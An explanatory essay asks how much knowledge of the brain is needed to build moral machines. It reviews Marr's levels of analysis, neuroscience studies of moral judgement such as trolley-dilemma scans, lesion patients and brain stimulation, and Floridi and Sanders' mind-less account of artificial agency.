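# How Much Must Be Known About the Brain to Build Moral Machines, and What Machine Ethics Has Taken from Neuroscience

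## The question and the terms it needs

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines that take moral considerations into account in their own decisions. An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes or acts on such decisions with some independence from its users. People are the obvious model for such a machine, and they make moral decisions with their brains, so some researchers have looked to neuroscience for help. Others think they can do without it.

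Suppose a hospital wants a machine that decides as a good nurse would. A patient tells the nurse in confidence that he has stopped taking his heart tablets. She talks it over with him, fails to change his mind, and tells the doctor. Whether the machine's builders must know how her brain did this depends on which of at least four things they want to reproduce.

### Verdicts, process, conduct, agency

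The least demanding target is moral judgement, where the machine gives the verdicts the nurse would give. Builders then need a good record of what good nurses decide and some way to extend it to the new cases that arise on hospital wards every night. They need no theory of her mind, let alone her brain. *Minimum levels of interpretability for artificial moral agents* (Vijayaraghavan and Badea, 2024) describes a "Moral Turing Test", due to Allen and colleagues, by which two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs have the same moral status. Vijayaraghavan and Badea object that a machine could pass by memorising enough pairs of situation and answer, with no guarantee about how it would respond to any situation outside the set.

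So one might also want the moral process, meaning verdicts reached the way the nurse reaches them. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction between moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. An article on that work in the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, illustrates relevance with a lie to one's spouse. The lie is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Likewise, the nurse's verdict should change if the tablets turn out to be vitamins, but not if the patient changes his name.

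A machine could be competent in this sense, responding to every relevant consideration, and still combine those considerations in a way no human being does. Whether that would count as moral reasoning depends on the definition. Burr and Keeling distinguish three in *Building machines that learn and think about morality*. Moral reasoning may be whatever the correct ethical theory demands, deliberation from an impartial point of view, or reasoning with concepts such as fairness, duty and blame as people in fact do it. Facts about human psychology belong in the machine's specification only under the third definition. Under that definition, however, a faithful copy of the nurse's reasoning would also copy the human tendency to be moved more easily by suffering nearby than by suffering on the other side of the world. The philosopher Peter Singer considers that difference in distance morally irrelevant.

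Moral conduct requires more than moral judgement. A nurse at the end of a double shift can judge rightly and still not make the call. Builders who want reliable conduct must know what turns judgement into action, which in people includes motivation and self-control. A machine may not need either. James Moor, a philosopher who did much to define the field, points out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) that people need free will and strength of character partly to resist temptation, and that engineers could leave the temptations out. A machine on a ward would certainly need to be able to notice that a remark about tablets calls for a decision. Moor thought computers' lack of common sense was probably the most serious objection to the whole project. Language models have since weakened that objection considerably.

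The most demanding target is a machine with full moral agency, one that is answerable for what it does and perhaps conscious. If the nurse gets it wrong, the hospital can hold her responsible and she can regret it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strong sense of moral competence that covers evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and denies that current language models have it. It is hard to say what a builder would have to know, because there is no agreed account of what consciousness depends on. If it depends on the brain's physical make-up, as some philosophers hold, this is the one target for which neurons might matter in themselves, not just as a source of ideas.

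Moor classifies the machines themselves, and much of the field uses his categories. *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design. A cash machine pays out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals, and a cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near, but neither makes a moral judgement. *Explicit ethical agents* identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. Moor describes them as acting from ethics, not merely according to it. *Full ethical agents* also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about things), and normal adult humans are the standard example. The lowest category is *ethical impact agents*, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments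 on time.

Moor recommended the explicit agent as the field's proper target, though in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) he allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. He also proposed that if a robot could justify its ethical decisions as persuasively as good human decision-makers justify theirs, that would be evidence of competence in that area. This test looked hard to pass at the time. But in 2026 Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the roadmap with Haas, told the UAB Reporter that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of humans, including the New York Times's ethics columnist. May does not conclude that the machines are competent. A system might produce a persuasive justification without having used it to reach the verdict, so passing Moor's test would reveal less about the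 system's process than he hoped.

### Three levels of description

To say how much a machine would have in common with the nurse, we need a way to describe the same system at different levels of abstraction. The usual one comes from *Vision* (1982) by the neuroscientist David Marr, who explained it using a supermarket cash register.

The top level, the *computational* level, describes what the device does and why. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the total, nor should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. On Marr's account, these constraints determine that addition is the right operation, without any description of the machinery.

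The next level is *representation and algorithm*, which covers how the numbers are written and the steps the device uses to combine them. To add the prices of two items at 37 and 25 in ordinary decimal notation, one adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, then adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 62. A binary machine adds 100101 and 011001 to get 111110, which is also 62. Both methods carry out the same computation using different symbols and individual steps.

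The lowest level is the *implementation*, which could be gears, transistors, or a child with a pencil. The child and the register may well follow the same algorithm. Marr's favourite illustration was a machine for playing noughts and crosses that two engineers built out of Tinkertoy, a wooden construction set. It ran a standard algorithm that cannot lose. Marr wrote that the three levels are coupled "but only loosely", so a choice at one level narrows the choices at the others without settling them.

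At the computational level, the nurse's judgement is a mapping from situations to verdicts, together with some reason why that mapping is the right one. The analogy with the register is already weaker here, because everyone agrees on what a grocery bill should do, but there is no agreed list of constraints that picks out the right verdict about the tablets. Rival ethical theories are, in effect, rival proposals for such a list. Neuroscience can't settle which proposal is right. At most, it can help describe the mapping that nurses, good and bad, actually follow.

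At the level of algorithm, she could arrive at "tell the doctor" in many ways. She might add up the likely harms and benefits of speaking and of keeping quiet, run down a ranked list of duties until one settles the matter, or recall the most similar case she has met. She might also feel a jolt of alarm for the patient and find her reasons afterwards. In ordinary cases all four procedures may give the same answer, but in unusual ones their answers diverge. As Marr observed of vision, different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits or short of information. Even a builder who cares only about the machine's verdicts therefore has reason to care how it reaches them. A ranked list fails when two duties clash that nobody thought to rank, and a search through memory fails when nothing similar has happened before.

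The implementation in her case is a living brain. Songhorian (2019), in *The Methods of Neuroethics*, applies the scheme to this subject, writing that if "moral computers" became possible, their implementation would differ from ours while the level of representation might remain identical. Songhorian assigns moral psychology to the level of representation and the neuroscience of moral judgement to the level of implementation. That division is probably too neat, because Marr himself thought that recordings from neurons could help somewhat in working out which representations a brain uses, though he urged extreme caution about such inferences.

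### Can the builder ignore the neurons?

The best-known reason to think so is multiple realisability, the thesis that physically different systems can carry out the same mental function. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as an example: people remember with the hippocampus, bees remember with quite different structures called mushroom bodies, and a silicon implant might one day do the same job.

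Multiple realizability entered philosophy as an objection to the view, held by some philosophers in the 1950s and 1960s, that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Hilary Putnam replied in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly. The view would require a single physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain and only when there is pain, and Putnam thought there was almost certainly no such state. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the point to the sciences of psychology and economics, arguing that their laws group together events that have nothing interesting in common in physical terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which an American sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who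 knows what he saw and what he intends can predict the next digit. A record of only his nerve impulses and muscle contractions would leave out the pattern that makes the prediction easy.

If moral judgement is like this, the builder of the nursing machine should study what nurses notice, believe and aim at, rather than their neurons. On the strongest versions of the view, cognitive science in general neither can nor should look to neuroscience for guidance.

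Some philosophers now doubt that multiple realisation is as common as Putnam supposed. A much-cited case concerns ferrets whose optic nerves experimenters had redirected to the auditory cortex. The animals could still see, which suggests that quite different tissue can support vision. But they saw much worse than normal ferrets, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. A builder working in silicon can concede most of this, because it is evidence about brains. The builder's problem is that multiple realisability doesn't help anyone find the nurse's algorithm. It implies only that the algorithm, once found, could run on other hardware.

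The main reply to those who would ignore the brain is that, in practice, the right algorithm may be impossible to find without looking at a system that already runs it. The philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski made this case in the 1980s. A release from UCSD (1988), Churchland's university, reports their view that so many computer models are possible that findings about the brain are indispensable for narrowing the search to those that match how people think. They did not mean that one should begin with every synapse. *What Is Computational Neuroscience* (1988) rejects both purely bottom-up and purely top-down strategies because some properties belong to whole networks and need concepts of their own.

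Marr's record can be read either way. He said that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, and could not be done. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio found that their first algorithm for depth vision was not the one the brain uses, and the decisive evidence came mainly from experiments on what people see rather than from neurons. Behavioural evidence can therefore also be used to distinguish algorithms. But Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, points out that Marr's own theory-first programme for vision ended in dead ends. Starting from theory worked for easy problems. In 1948, for example, Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could locate a sound from the delay between the two ears, long before there was evidence of such a circuit. For hard problems like recognising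 objects, Pillow argues that it is difficult even to state the computation usefully, and he thinks it is often better to look at the data first.

But learning from very large sets of examples overtook Marr's methods in computer vision. Engineers did not copy the algorithm from the visual cortex, though the idea of an artificial neural network owes something to the brain. Builders of moral machines therefore have a third option besides ethical theory and neurons. They can let a machine find its own algorithm from many human verdicts, without ever learning whether the nurse uses the same one. That may be enough for the machine to make the same judgements as she does. If the aim is for it to use the same process, the reply still applies, because somebody has to find out what the nurse's process is, and evidence from her brain may rule out processes that are consistent with her behaviour.

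### Neuroethics, and whose knowledge is in question

Evidence of that sort comes from neuroethics. In 2002 the Dana Foundation brought neuroscientists and ethicists together to map out the field, by which most of them meant the ethical problems that brain science creates. One participant, the philosopher Adina Roskies, thought this left out what was new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuroethics* recounts how she divided the field in two. The *ethics of neuroscience* deals with questions such as whether healthy students may take drugs to improve their memory, or who may monitor a person's brain. The *neuroscience of ethics* studies the biological basis of moral thought and behaviour, and how knowledge of it might change our ethical views. Critics have objected that the latter is science, not ethics, and others would widen it to the cognitive science of ethics, since much of what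 we know about the brain comes from outside neuroscience. The label matters little to a builder of moral machines, who would look for the nurse's algorithm in the neuroscience of ethics. The ethics of neuroscience becomes relevant mainly when someone proposes to scan or copy a brain.

Discussions of moral machines often blur the distinction between what a builder must know and what the finished system must contain. The designers of a cash machine have thought about theft and fair dealing, but the machine itself contains only a withdrawal limit. Moor suggests that a robot without feelings could infer what a patient feels by using a database of human needs and of the outward signs of emotion. The robot's builders would still have to understand a good deal about emotion.

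A system could also end up with moral distinctions that its builders never formulated and cannot find in it. This could happen if a machine acquired ethical insight through the training of a neural network, a possibility Moor mentions. The extreme case would be a working copy of the nurse's entire brain. It would contain whatever makes her a good nurse, along with everything else about her, and the people who made it might have no idea which parts make her good at her job.

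## What studies of the brain show about moral judgement and conduct

Neuroscientists have learned most of what they know about the brain's role in morality since 2000. They scan healthy people judging moral cases, test patients with damage to a known part of the brain, and briefly disturb a small region of a healthy brain to see which judgements change. Scans are the easiest evidence to collect but the hardest to interpret. The scanning study that prompted much of this research began with a puzzle in moral philosophy.

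### The footbridge dilemma in a scanner

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it acceptable to hit a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most reject pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, even if that is the only way to save the five. Yet most approve of turning the trolley when the side track loops back to the main one, so that only the body of the person on it keeps the trolley from reaching the five. Both pushing the stranger and turning the trolley onto the loop use a person as a means, so that feature alone doesn't seem to explain why most people reject pushing.

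Greene (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, asked why people answer this way, not whether they are right. He proposed that the thought of pushing a man to his death provokes a strong emotional response and the thought of hitting a switch does not. He and his colleagues tested this in two experiments with nine undergraduates each. The volunteers judged 60 dilemmas inside an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough sign of neural activity.

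The team classed a moral dilemma as *personal* if the action was likely to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and did more than deflect an existing threat onto someone else. Pushing the stranger met these criteria, as did taking one person's organs to save five others. *Impersonal* dilemmas included whether to flip the switch and whether to keep the money in a lost wallet. For comparison, the team also used non-moral questions, such as whether to take a bus or a train.

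Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the other two kinds in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus, all of which earlier researchers had linked to emotion. They produced less activity in parietal areas linked to working memory. Brain activity during impersonal moral dilemmas was more like activity during the bus-or-train questions than during the footbridge dilemma.

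Greene also predicted that people who approved of a personal harm would answer slowly, because they would first have to overcome an emotional objection. In the second experiment approvals were slow, including in added cases where approval was the popular answer, such as smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers do not find and kill everyone in hiding. But in 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the reaction times and found that a few dilemmas with almost no approvals had produced the overall difference.

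The theory survived in a developed form. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, 2004) reported that difficult personal dilemmas also activate the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, regions associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control. According to the resulting dual-process theory, a fast emotional process produces an aversion to smothering the baby, while a slow deliberate process weighs the number of lives at stake. When the two processes favour different answers, the control regions help to resolve the conflict. Verdicts that favour greater total welfare, which psychologists call *utilitarian*, come mainly from the deliberate process.

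How good is the evidence that the fast process is emotional? Greene's group labelled the regions emotional because they had been active in earlier studies of emotion. But an active region is weak evidence for a particular mental process if many processes activate it. Suppose a region is active in 80 per cent of tasks that involve emotion and in 40 per cent of tasks that do not, and that emotion was a fifty-fifty possibility before the scan. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the region active raises the probability of emotion to

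0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

This evidence is limited. The regions are also active when people recall their own past or think about what others are thinking. In a follow-up with five volunteers, Greene's group found that emotional words produced no significant extra activity in them. Greene reasonably concluded that merely reading emotional words could not explain his main result. The finding also suggests that calling these regions emotional somewhat overstated their link to emotion. For technical reasons, the scanner could not image the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, which some researchers thought especially important to moral judgement.

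### Patients who give unusual verdicts

Even a perfect measurement of emotion would not show whether the emotion caused the verdict or followed from it. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) made this point about the imaging studies in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. They instead studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps to bring emotion and value into decisions. Because their emotions are blunted, these patients should approve of pushing more often than other people if emotion causes the refusal to push, but should answer like everyone else if emotion only follows the verdict.

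The six patients had all suffered the damage as adults, four from a burst aneurysm and two from surgery to remove a tumour. Their intelligence was generally intact, but they lacked the normal skin responses to emotionally charged pictures, and their families reported that they showed little empathy, embarrassment or guilt. Koenigs and colleagues used 50 scenarios to compare them with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

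The groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral and impersonal scenarios. On the 21 personal ones, the odds that a patient approved were 2.81 times those for a healthy volunteer and 3.30 times those for someone with damage elsewhere. If healthy people split evenly on a dilemma, an odds ratio of 2.81 would mean that about 74 per cent of the patients approved.

The whole effect came from 13 "high-conflict" scenarios, such as smothering the baby, on which the comparison groups disagreed among themselves. Patients approved more often than the comparison groups in all 13. Every patient refused in the other eight, such as abandoning a baby because it is a burden, so the damage had not made them indifferent to harm. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fell back on explicit rules, one against harming people and one in favour of saving as many as possible. These rules give the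 same answer about abandoning the baby but conflict over smothering one, and the patients lacked the feeling that usually weighs against the killing.

This is better evidence about cause than a scan can provide, but six patients are very few. Their difference from healthy people was barely significant after correction (p = 0.04, or 0.05 for the high-conflict cases alone). Other groups have since found the same result. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of the lesion studies, describes more utilitarian verdicts, faster decisions and weaker skin responses as the typical pattern in personal dilemmas.

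It is less clear that reduced emotion explains the pattern. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept or refuse, which leaves both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people, although refusing costs them money. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage weakens both concern for others and control over anger, which the game provokes. *The role of social cognition in decision making* treats the conflict between the two results as a reason to doubt any simple explanation based on emotional responsiveness. It also notes that the game's players won and lost real money, whereas the moral dilemmas were hypothetical. We do not know what the same patients would do on a real footbridge.

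McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested patients who had lost tissue in the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. These patients approved of utilitarian options less often than healthy people, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal. That fits the idea that stronger emotion leads people to reject these options more often. But the hippocampus is known mainly for its role in memory and imagining scenes, so the way people picture a dilemma probably matters as well.

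### Knowing the rules and living by them

People who suffer this kind of damage as adults have no trouble stating social and moral rules, but often can't run their lives. Greene and Haidt (2002) describe them as unable to "feel their way through life". They are more likely to hurt themselves than to hurt others.

A card game invented at the University of Iowa suggests what goes wrong in patients with ventromedial damage. Players draw from four decks. Two pay $100 a card but carry penalties that leave the player $250 worse off over every ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card but leave the player $250 better off. Healthy players come to prefer the lower-paying decks, and after a while their skin response rises just before they reach for a risky one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the high-paying decks and don't develop this warning response, although their skin reacts normally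 to a sudden loud noise. The Iowa researchers think that such emotional signals normally direct attention to the likely consequences of an act. Without them, a patient may know a rule and still fail to apply it when making a choice.

People who suffered the damage before they had learned any rules are much rarer. Greene and Haidt contrast the adult patients with two young people whom Steven Anderson and colleagues described in 1999. One was run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other had a tumour removed from the right frontal lobe at three months. Both seemed to recover well and grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally. By their early twenties both lied, stole and assaulted people, showed no remorse, and had neglected their own children. They did reasonably well on standard intelligence tests but failed the card game, as the adult patients do.

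But unlike the adult patients, these two did not know the rules well either. When told about a man who must steal a drug to save his wife's life, they reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as a child of about ten typically does. Anderson's group suggested that the damage had disrupted the system of reward and punishment through which children acquire moral knowledge, whereas the adult patients had acquired that knowledge before their brains were damaged.

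Two cases are weak evidence, especially as the damage affected both sides of one brain and only the right side of the other. Later work supports the main point. Anderson and Tranel (2009) found lasting social impairment in people whose prefrontal cortex was damaged in the first years of life, but not in a comparison group with childhood damage outside the frontal lobes. The severity of the impairment varied somewhat. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* describes a person with early damage who thought it acceptable to lie on a résumé or to harm an annoying boss.

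For anyone building a moral machine, the adult patients are more instructive than the children. The adults would do well on most written tests of moral knowledge, but they do not act on what they know. A hospital that checked only whether its nursing machine knew the confidentiality rules could approve one with the same defect. The children's cases add that the signals that lead people to act on moral knowledge also seem necessary for them to acquire it. A machine might acquire that knowledge another way, in which case good moral knowledge would be even weaker evidence of good conduct.

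### Reading intentions

If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, our verdict depends heavily on whether she misread the label or meant to poison him. Scans had shown that the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, is very active when people think about what others believe and intend. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) tested whether moral judgement needs this region by disrupting it in healthy people with transcranial magnetic stimulation. This technique uses a magnetic field at the scalp to induce weak currents that briefly interfere with the neurons underneath.

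Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation* describes two experiments on how magnetic stimulation of the brain affects moral judgement. In the first, eight volunteers received 25 minutes of stimulation and then rated actions from one (forbidden) to seven (permissible). In the second, twelve volunteers received half-second bursts as they made their judgements. In one scenario, described in MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets*, a man lets his girlfriend walk across a bridge that he knows to be unsafe, and she crosses unhurt. People judged such failed attempts at harm more leniently after stimulation than after stimulation of a nearby control site, and seemed to rely more on the outcome. Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, told MIT News that the stimulation biases judgements but does not reverse them.

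Later experiments also found that the region matters, but they differ on what it does. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, note that stimulation sometimes mainly changes how people judge failed attempts and sometimes mainly how they judge accidents, and they think the region may do more than one job. Obeso, Moisa and colleagues (2018), in *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict*, gave people choices about donations that set moral value against money, and concluded that the region signals conflict between the two. The temporoparietal junction is also not the only region involved in judging intentions. The review of lesion studies reports that patients with ventromedial damage also judge by outcomes and neglect what the person meant to do.

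A larger experiment has begun to trace how the regions interact. In *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* (2026), 66 adults watched clips of deliberate harm, accidental harm or neutral actions while doing an unrelated attention task. The researchers delivered single magnetic pulses and recorded the brain's electrical response. A pulse to the right temporoparietal junction produced a stronger response at the front of the brain during deliberate harm than during accidents, within about 20 to 65 milliseconds. Pulses to the left temporoparietal junction, or to an area that processes touch, had no comparable effect. This is good evidence of a fast link between the two regions. The evidence connecting that link to moral judgement is weaker, because it is only a correlation between people's responses to deliberate harm and how harshly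 they judged it.

Magnetic stimulation experiments have supported dual-process theory less consistently. If the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex supports the counting of lives, disturbing it should make people less utilitarian. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* lists an experiment by Jeurissen and colleagues in which disturbing the region on the right had that effect in personal dilemmas. Tassy disturbed the same general region in 24 men and found that they gave *more* utilitarian answers when judging whether an act was permissible. Tassy asked separately whether the men would perform the act themselves, because people's judgements and choices may differ. Most experiments ask only one of the two questions.

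### What psychopaths know

Psychopathy seems to offer a test of whether a person can know right from wrong and not care. The psychologist James Blair argued that psychopaths' moral knowledge is itself defective. He based this on a task in which people say whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority permitted it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is still wrong. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that Blair's small sample of psychopaths did not distinguish conventional rules from moral ones in this way.

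Blair traced the failure to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. Greene and Young (2020) explain in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making* that the amygdala is crucial for learning to associate things with reward or punishment. Roughly, when a child hits another child, the victim cries, and the crying is unpleasant to hear. After enough of this, the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant too. A child who does not form this association may still learn that hitting is against the rules, but only in the way he learns that talking in class is. Greene and Young cite brain scans that fit this account. The ventromedial and orbitofrontal cortex responded more weakly to signs of distress in psychopathic prisoners, and the amygdala showed a similar pattern in young people with psychopathic traits.

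Somebody who saw all rules as conventions should say that permission makes anything acceptable. Blair's psychopaths instead tended to say that nothing was acceptable, whoever permitted it, perhaps because they were prisoners who wanted to look reformed. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) repeated the test on 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, using a forced choice between moral and conventional wrongs that left less room for strategic answers. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but some components of the score did, and so did IQ. The paper concludes that the evidence is too thin to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong, but it does not show that their knowledge is normal.

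Other tests also find smaller differences than expected. Cima (2010) found that psychopaths judged personal and impersonal dilemmas much as healthy people and other offenders did. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) call it puzzling that psychopaths can have normal moral knowledge and still behave immorally, though they found psychopathic offenders more lenient about accidental harm. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study of American workers that asked some participants whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. People high in psychopathy differed in their own standards and, to some extent, in their understanding of society's.

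Cima's result is also a problem for the emotional account of the footbridge case. If blunted feeling makes the ventromedial patients more utilitarian, psychopaths should be more utilitarian too, but in her study they were not. Either the two groups lack different feelings or people can reach the ordinary verdict without much feeling, and which of these is true matters to anyone building a moral machine.

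### No moral part to copy

Early researchers hoped to find brain regions devoted to morality. They compared responses to moral and non-moral statements, matched for emotional and social content, and looked for remaining differences in brain activity. Young (2012) describes how the field soon turned to the general processes those studies had tried to control for, such as emotion and reasoning about other minds.

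William Casebeer and Patricia Churchland had reached a similar conclusion in 2003, in a review called *The Neural Mechanisms of Moral Cognition*. They argued that the brain has no moral module, meaning no self-contained part that does only moral thinking. Moral judgement draws on emotion, understanding of other people and abstract reasoning, and it needs many regions working together. Later evidence mostly supports them. Every region in the studies above also does non-moral work. For example, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex matters in a card game with no moral content.

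Each type of moral concern might still have its own module. Moral foundations theory holds that people have several separate moral sensitivities, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (Hopp, Amir and colleagues, 2023) reports brain scans of 64 people judging short descriptions of wrongdoing. Moral violations, compared with breaches of convention, reliably engaged areas that people use to think about other minds. A machine-learning program could also use the pattern of activity to identify which foundation a person was judging, according to a release from UC Santa Barbara. Hopp and colleagues conclude that each foundation draws on brain areas used for social thinking in general and also has its own distinct pattern of activity.

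Distinct neural signatures could come from the same general capacities engaged in different proportions, rather than from separate modules. Disloyalty, for example, may call for more thought about groups, and cruelty for more thought about pain. Chen (2025) found a similar mixture of distinct and shared patterns when volunteers watched a full-length film in the scanner with no task to perform. The scenes varied along four dimensions that Chen labels virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion. The patterns for the four differed markedly but overlapped, particularly in the temporoparietal junction. A film is closer to life than a trolley problem, but because the viewers gave no verdicts, it is harder to know which moral judgements they made, if any.

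These findings mean that a builder cannot copy the "moral part" of the nurse's brain and attach it to a machine, because no such part exists. A copy of her ventromedial cortex alone would have nothing to attach value to, because it needs the rest of her brain to recognise the patient, remember what he said about his tablets, and work out what he wants and fears. But engineers may not have to copy the entire brain. If moral judgement comes from several general capacities acting together, they could try to build each capacity in their own way, and many were already working on memory and planning for other reasons. They would then have to get the parts to work together, and neuroscience offers much less help with that.

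### How far this gets a builder

At Marr's computational level, these studies help to list what human moral verdicts depend on: whether the harm is physical and direct, whether the person intended it, how things turned out, and whether the wrongness depends on somebody's authority. The list is useful, but most of it comes from asking people questions. Philosophers were familiar with the contrast between the switch and footbridge cases well before anyone scanned people's brains as they considered it. The list is also skewed towards deadly emergencies between strangers, which are a small part of moral life on a hospital ward.

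At the level of implementation, researchers have a rough map of regions, some evidence from damage and stimulation about which ones are necessary, and a few known links between them. In Greene's second experiment, the smallest unit of the image was a cube three millimetres across, which would contain several hundred thousand neurons, and the scanner took one picture every two seconds. Measurements this coarse can show that a region is more active than usual, but not the steps of a calculation.

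Those steps belong to the level of algorithm, and here the builder gets least. Consider how many procedures fit the patients with ventromedial damage. Suppose people approve of a sacrifice when

*aL* − *bE* > 0,

where *L* is the net number of lives saved, *E* is the emotional aversion to the act, and *a* and *b* are the weights they give to each. The patients might feel less aversion, so that *E* is small. They might feel it and give it too little weight, so that *b* is small. Or they might not weigh anything, and instead run through a list of rules on which saving lives happens to rank high. All three predict that patients will approve more often of smothering the crying baby. All three also predict that they will refuse to abandon a baby because it is a burden, since that saves nobody. The patients' flat skin responses favour a small *E*, but the other two remain possible.

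A programmer would have to choose between them, and would also need to know how a brain arrives at *E*. Dual-process theory names two contributors and holds that they compete, but it does not specify what either one computes. Some theorists have since tried to specify this by treating them as two learning algorithms. None of these experiments explains how the nurse recognises that a passing remark about tablets calls for a moral decision, because the experimenter has always identified the moral decision for the volunteers.

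## Floridi and Sanders: moral agents defined without reference to minds or brains

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) define moral agency so that it doesn't matter whether neuroscience can yet supply the steps by which a nurse reaches her verdict. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, and J. W. Sanders, a computer scientist, were both at Oxford at the time, and their paper now has more than 700 citations. Their argument doesn't rely on the brain at all, though lists of machine ethics inspired by neuroscience sometimes include the paper. They call their subject "mind-less morality" and conclude that a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility.

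### Deciding what to observe

People have never agreed on what an agent is. Floridi and Sanders think this is because people want an absolute definition, when any definition depends on which features of a thing one considers. Alan Turing had the same problem with "intelligence". He avoided it by first fixing what the judge could observe, a typed conversation with a hidden partner, and then saying what a machine had to do to pass.

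The method starts with *observables*, which are variables with a specified range of values and a statement of the feature each stands for, such as a patient's temperature in degrees. A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables. In the paper's example, three people are discussing what is probably a car. A collector mentions its single previous owner, a mechanic its replacement engine, and an economist the price of spare parts. Each describes the car at a different level. A buyer who considered everything the collector and the mechanic look at would be working at a lower, more concrete level than either. There are as many levels as there are sets of things to record, unlike Marr's three levels, which are kinds of question about a system.

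The values of all the observables at one moment make up the system's *state*, and a change from one state to another is a *transition*. A transition is external if it takes input from the environment or gives output to it, and internal otherwise. Whether a transition counts as internal or external also depends on the level of abstraction. If we record a car's speed but not the position of its accelerator pedal, the car seems to speed up by itself. If we also record the pedal's position, we can see that the car is responding to its driver.

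Now let *s* be the state, *i* the input, and *T* the rule that takes the system from one state to the next. A system is an agent, at a given level, if it meets three criteria there:

- *Interactivity*: the system and its environment can act on each other, for example when an input *i* changes *s*.
- *Autonomy*: the system can change state without responding directly to anything, so *s* sometimes changes when no *i* arrives.
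- *Adaptability*: the system's interactions can change *T* itself.

Floridi and Sanders need criteria of this kind because a looser definition, such as anything that affects its surroundings, would make an earthquake an agent. Whether something counts as interactive also depends on how long it is observed. A rock does nothing in thirty seconds of video, but over a long enough period it erodes and so counts as interactive.

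### A machine made of matchboxes

Menace, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which Donald Michie described in 1961, best illustrates the method. It has about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which it might have to move. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square on the board. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays that square. If Menace loses the game, he removes the bead he drew from each box he used. If the game is tied, he puts each bead back with one more of the same colour, and if Menace wins, with three more.

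Allowing for symmetry, Menace can open in the centre, a corner or an edge. Suppose the opening box starts with four beads for each, so that Menace opens in the centre one time in three. If it does so and wins, the box has 7 centre beads out of 15, and the chance of a centre opening rises to 47 per cent. If it loses, the box has 3 out of 11, and the chance falls to 27 per cent. After enough games with such adjustments, Menace never loses.

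Floridi and Sanders do not count Menace as an agent when an observer watches a single game and sees only the board. They count it as interactive and autonomous at this level, because it responds to its opponent and picks its moves by some hidden process, but the observer cannot see it learn from one game.

Someone who watches a whole tournament sees Menace start badly and improve, so the rule by which it chooses moves must be changing. At this level it is adaptive, and so it is an agent.

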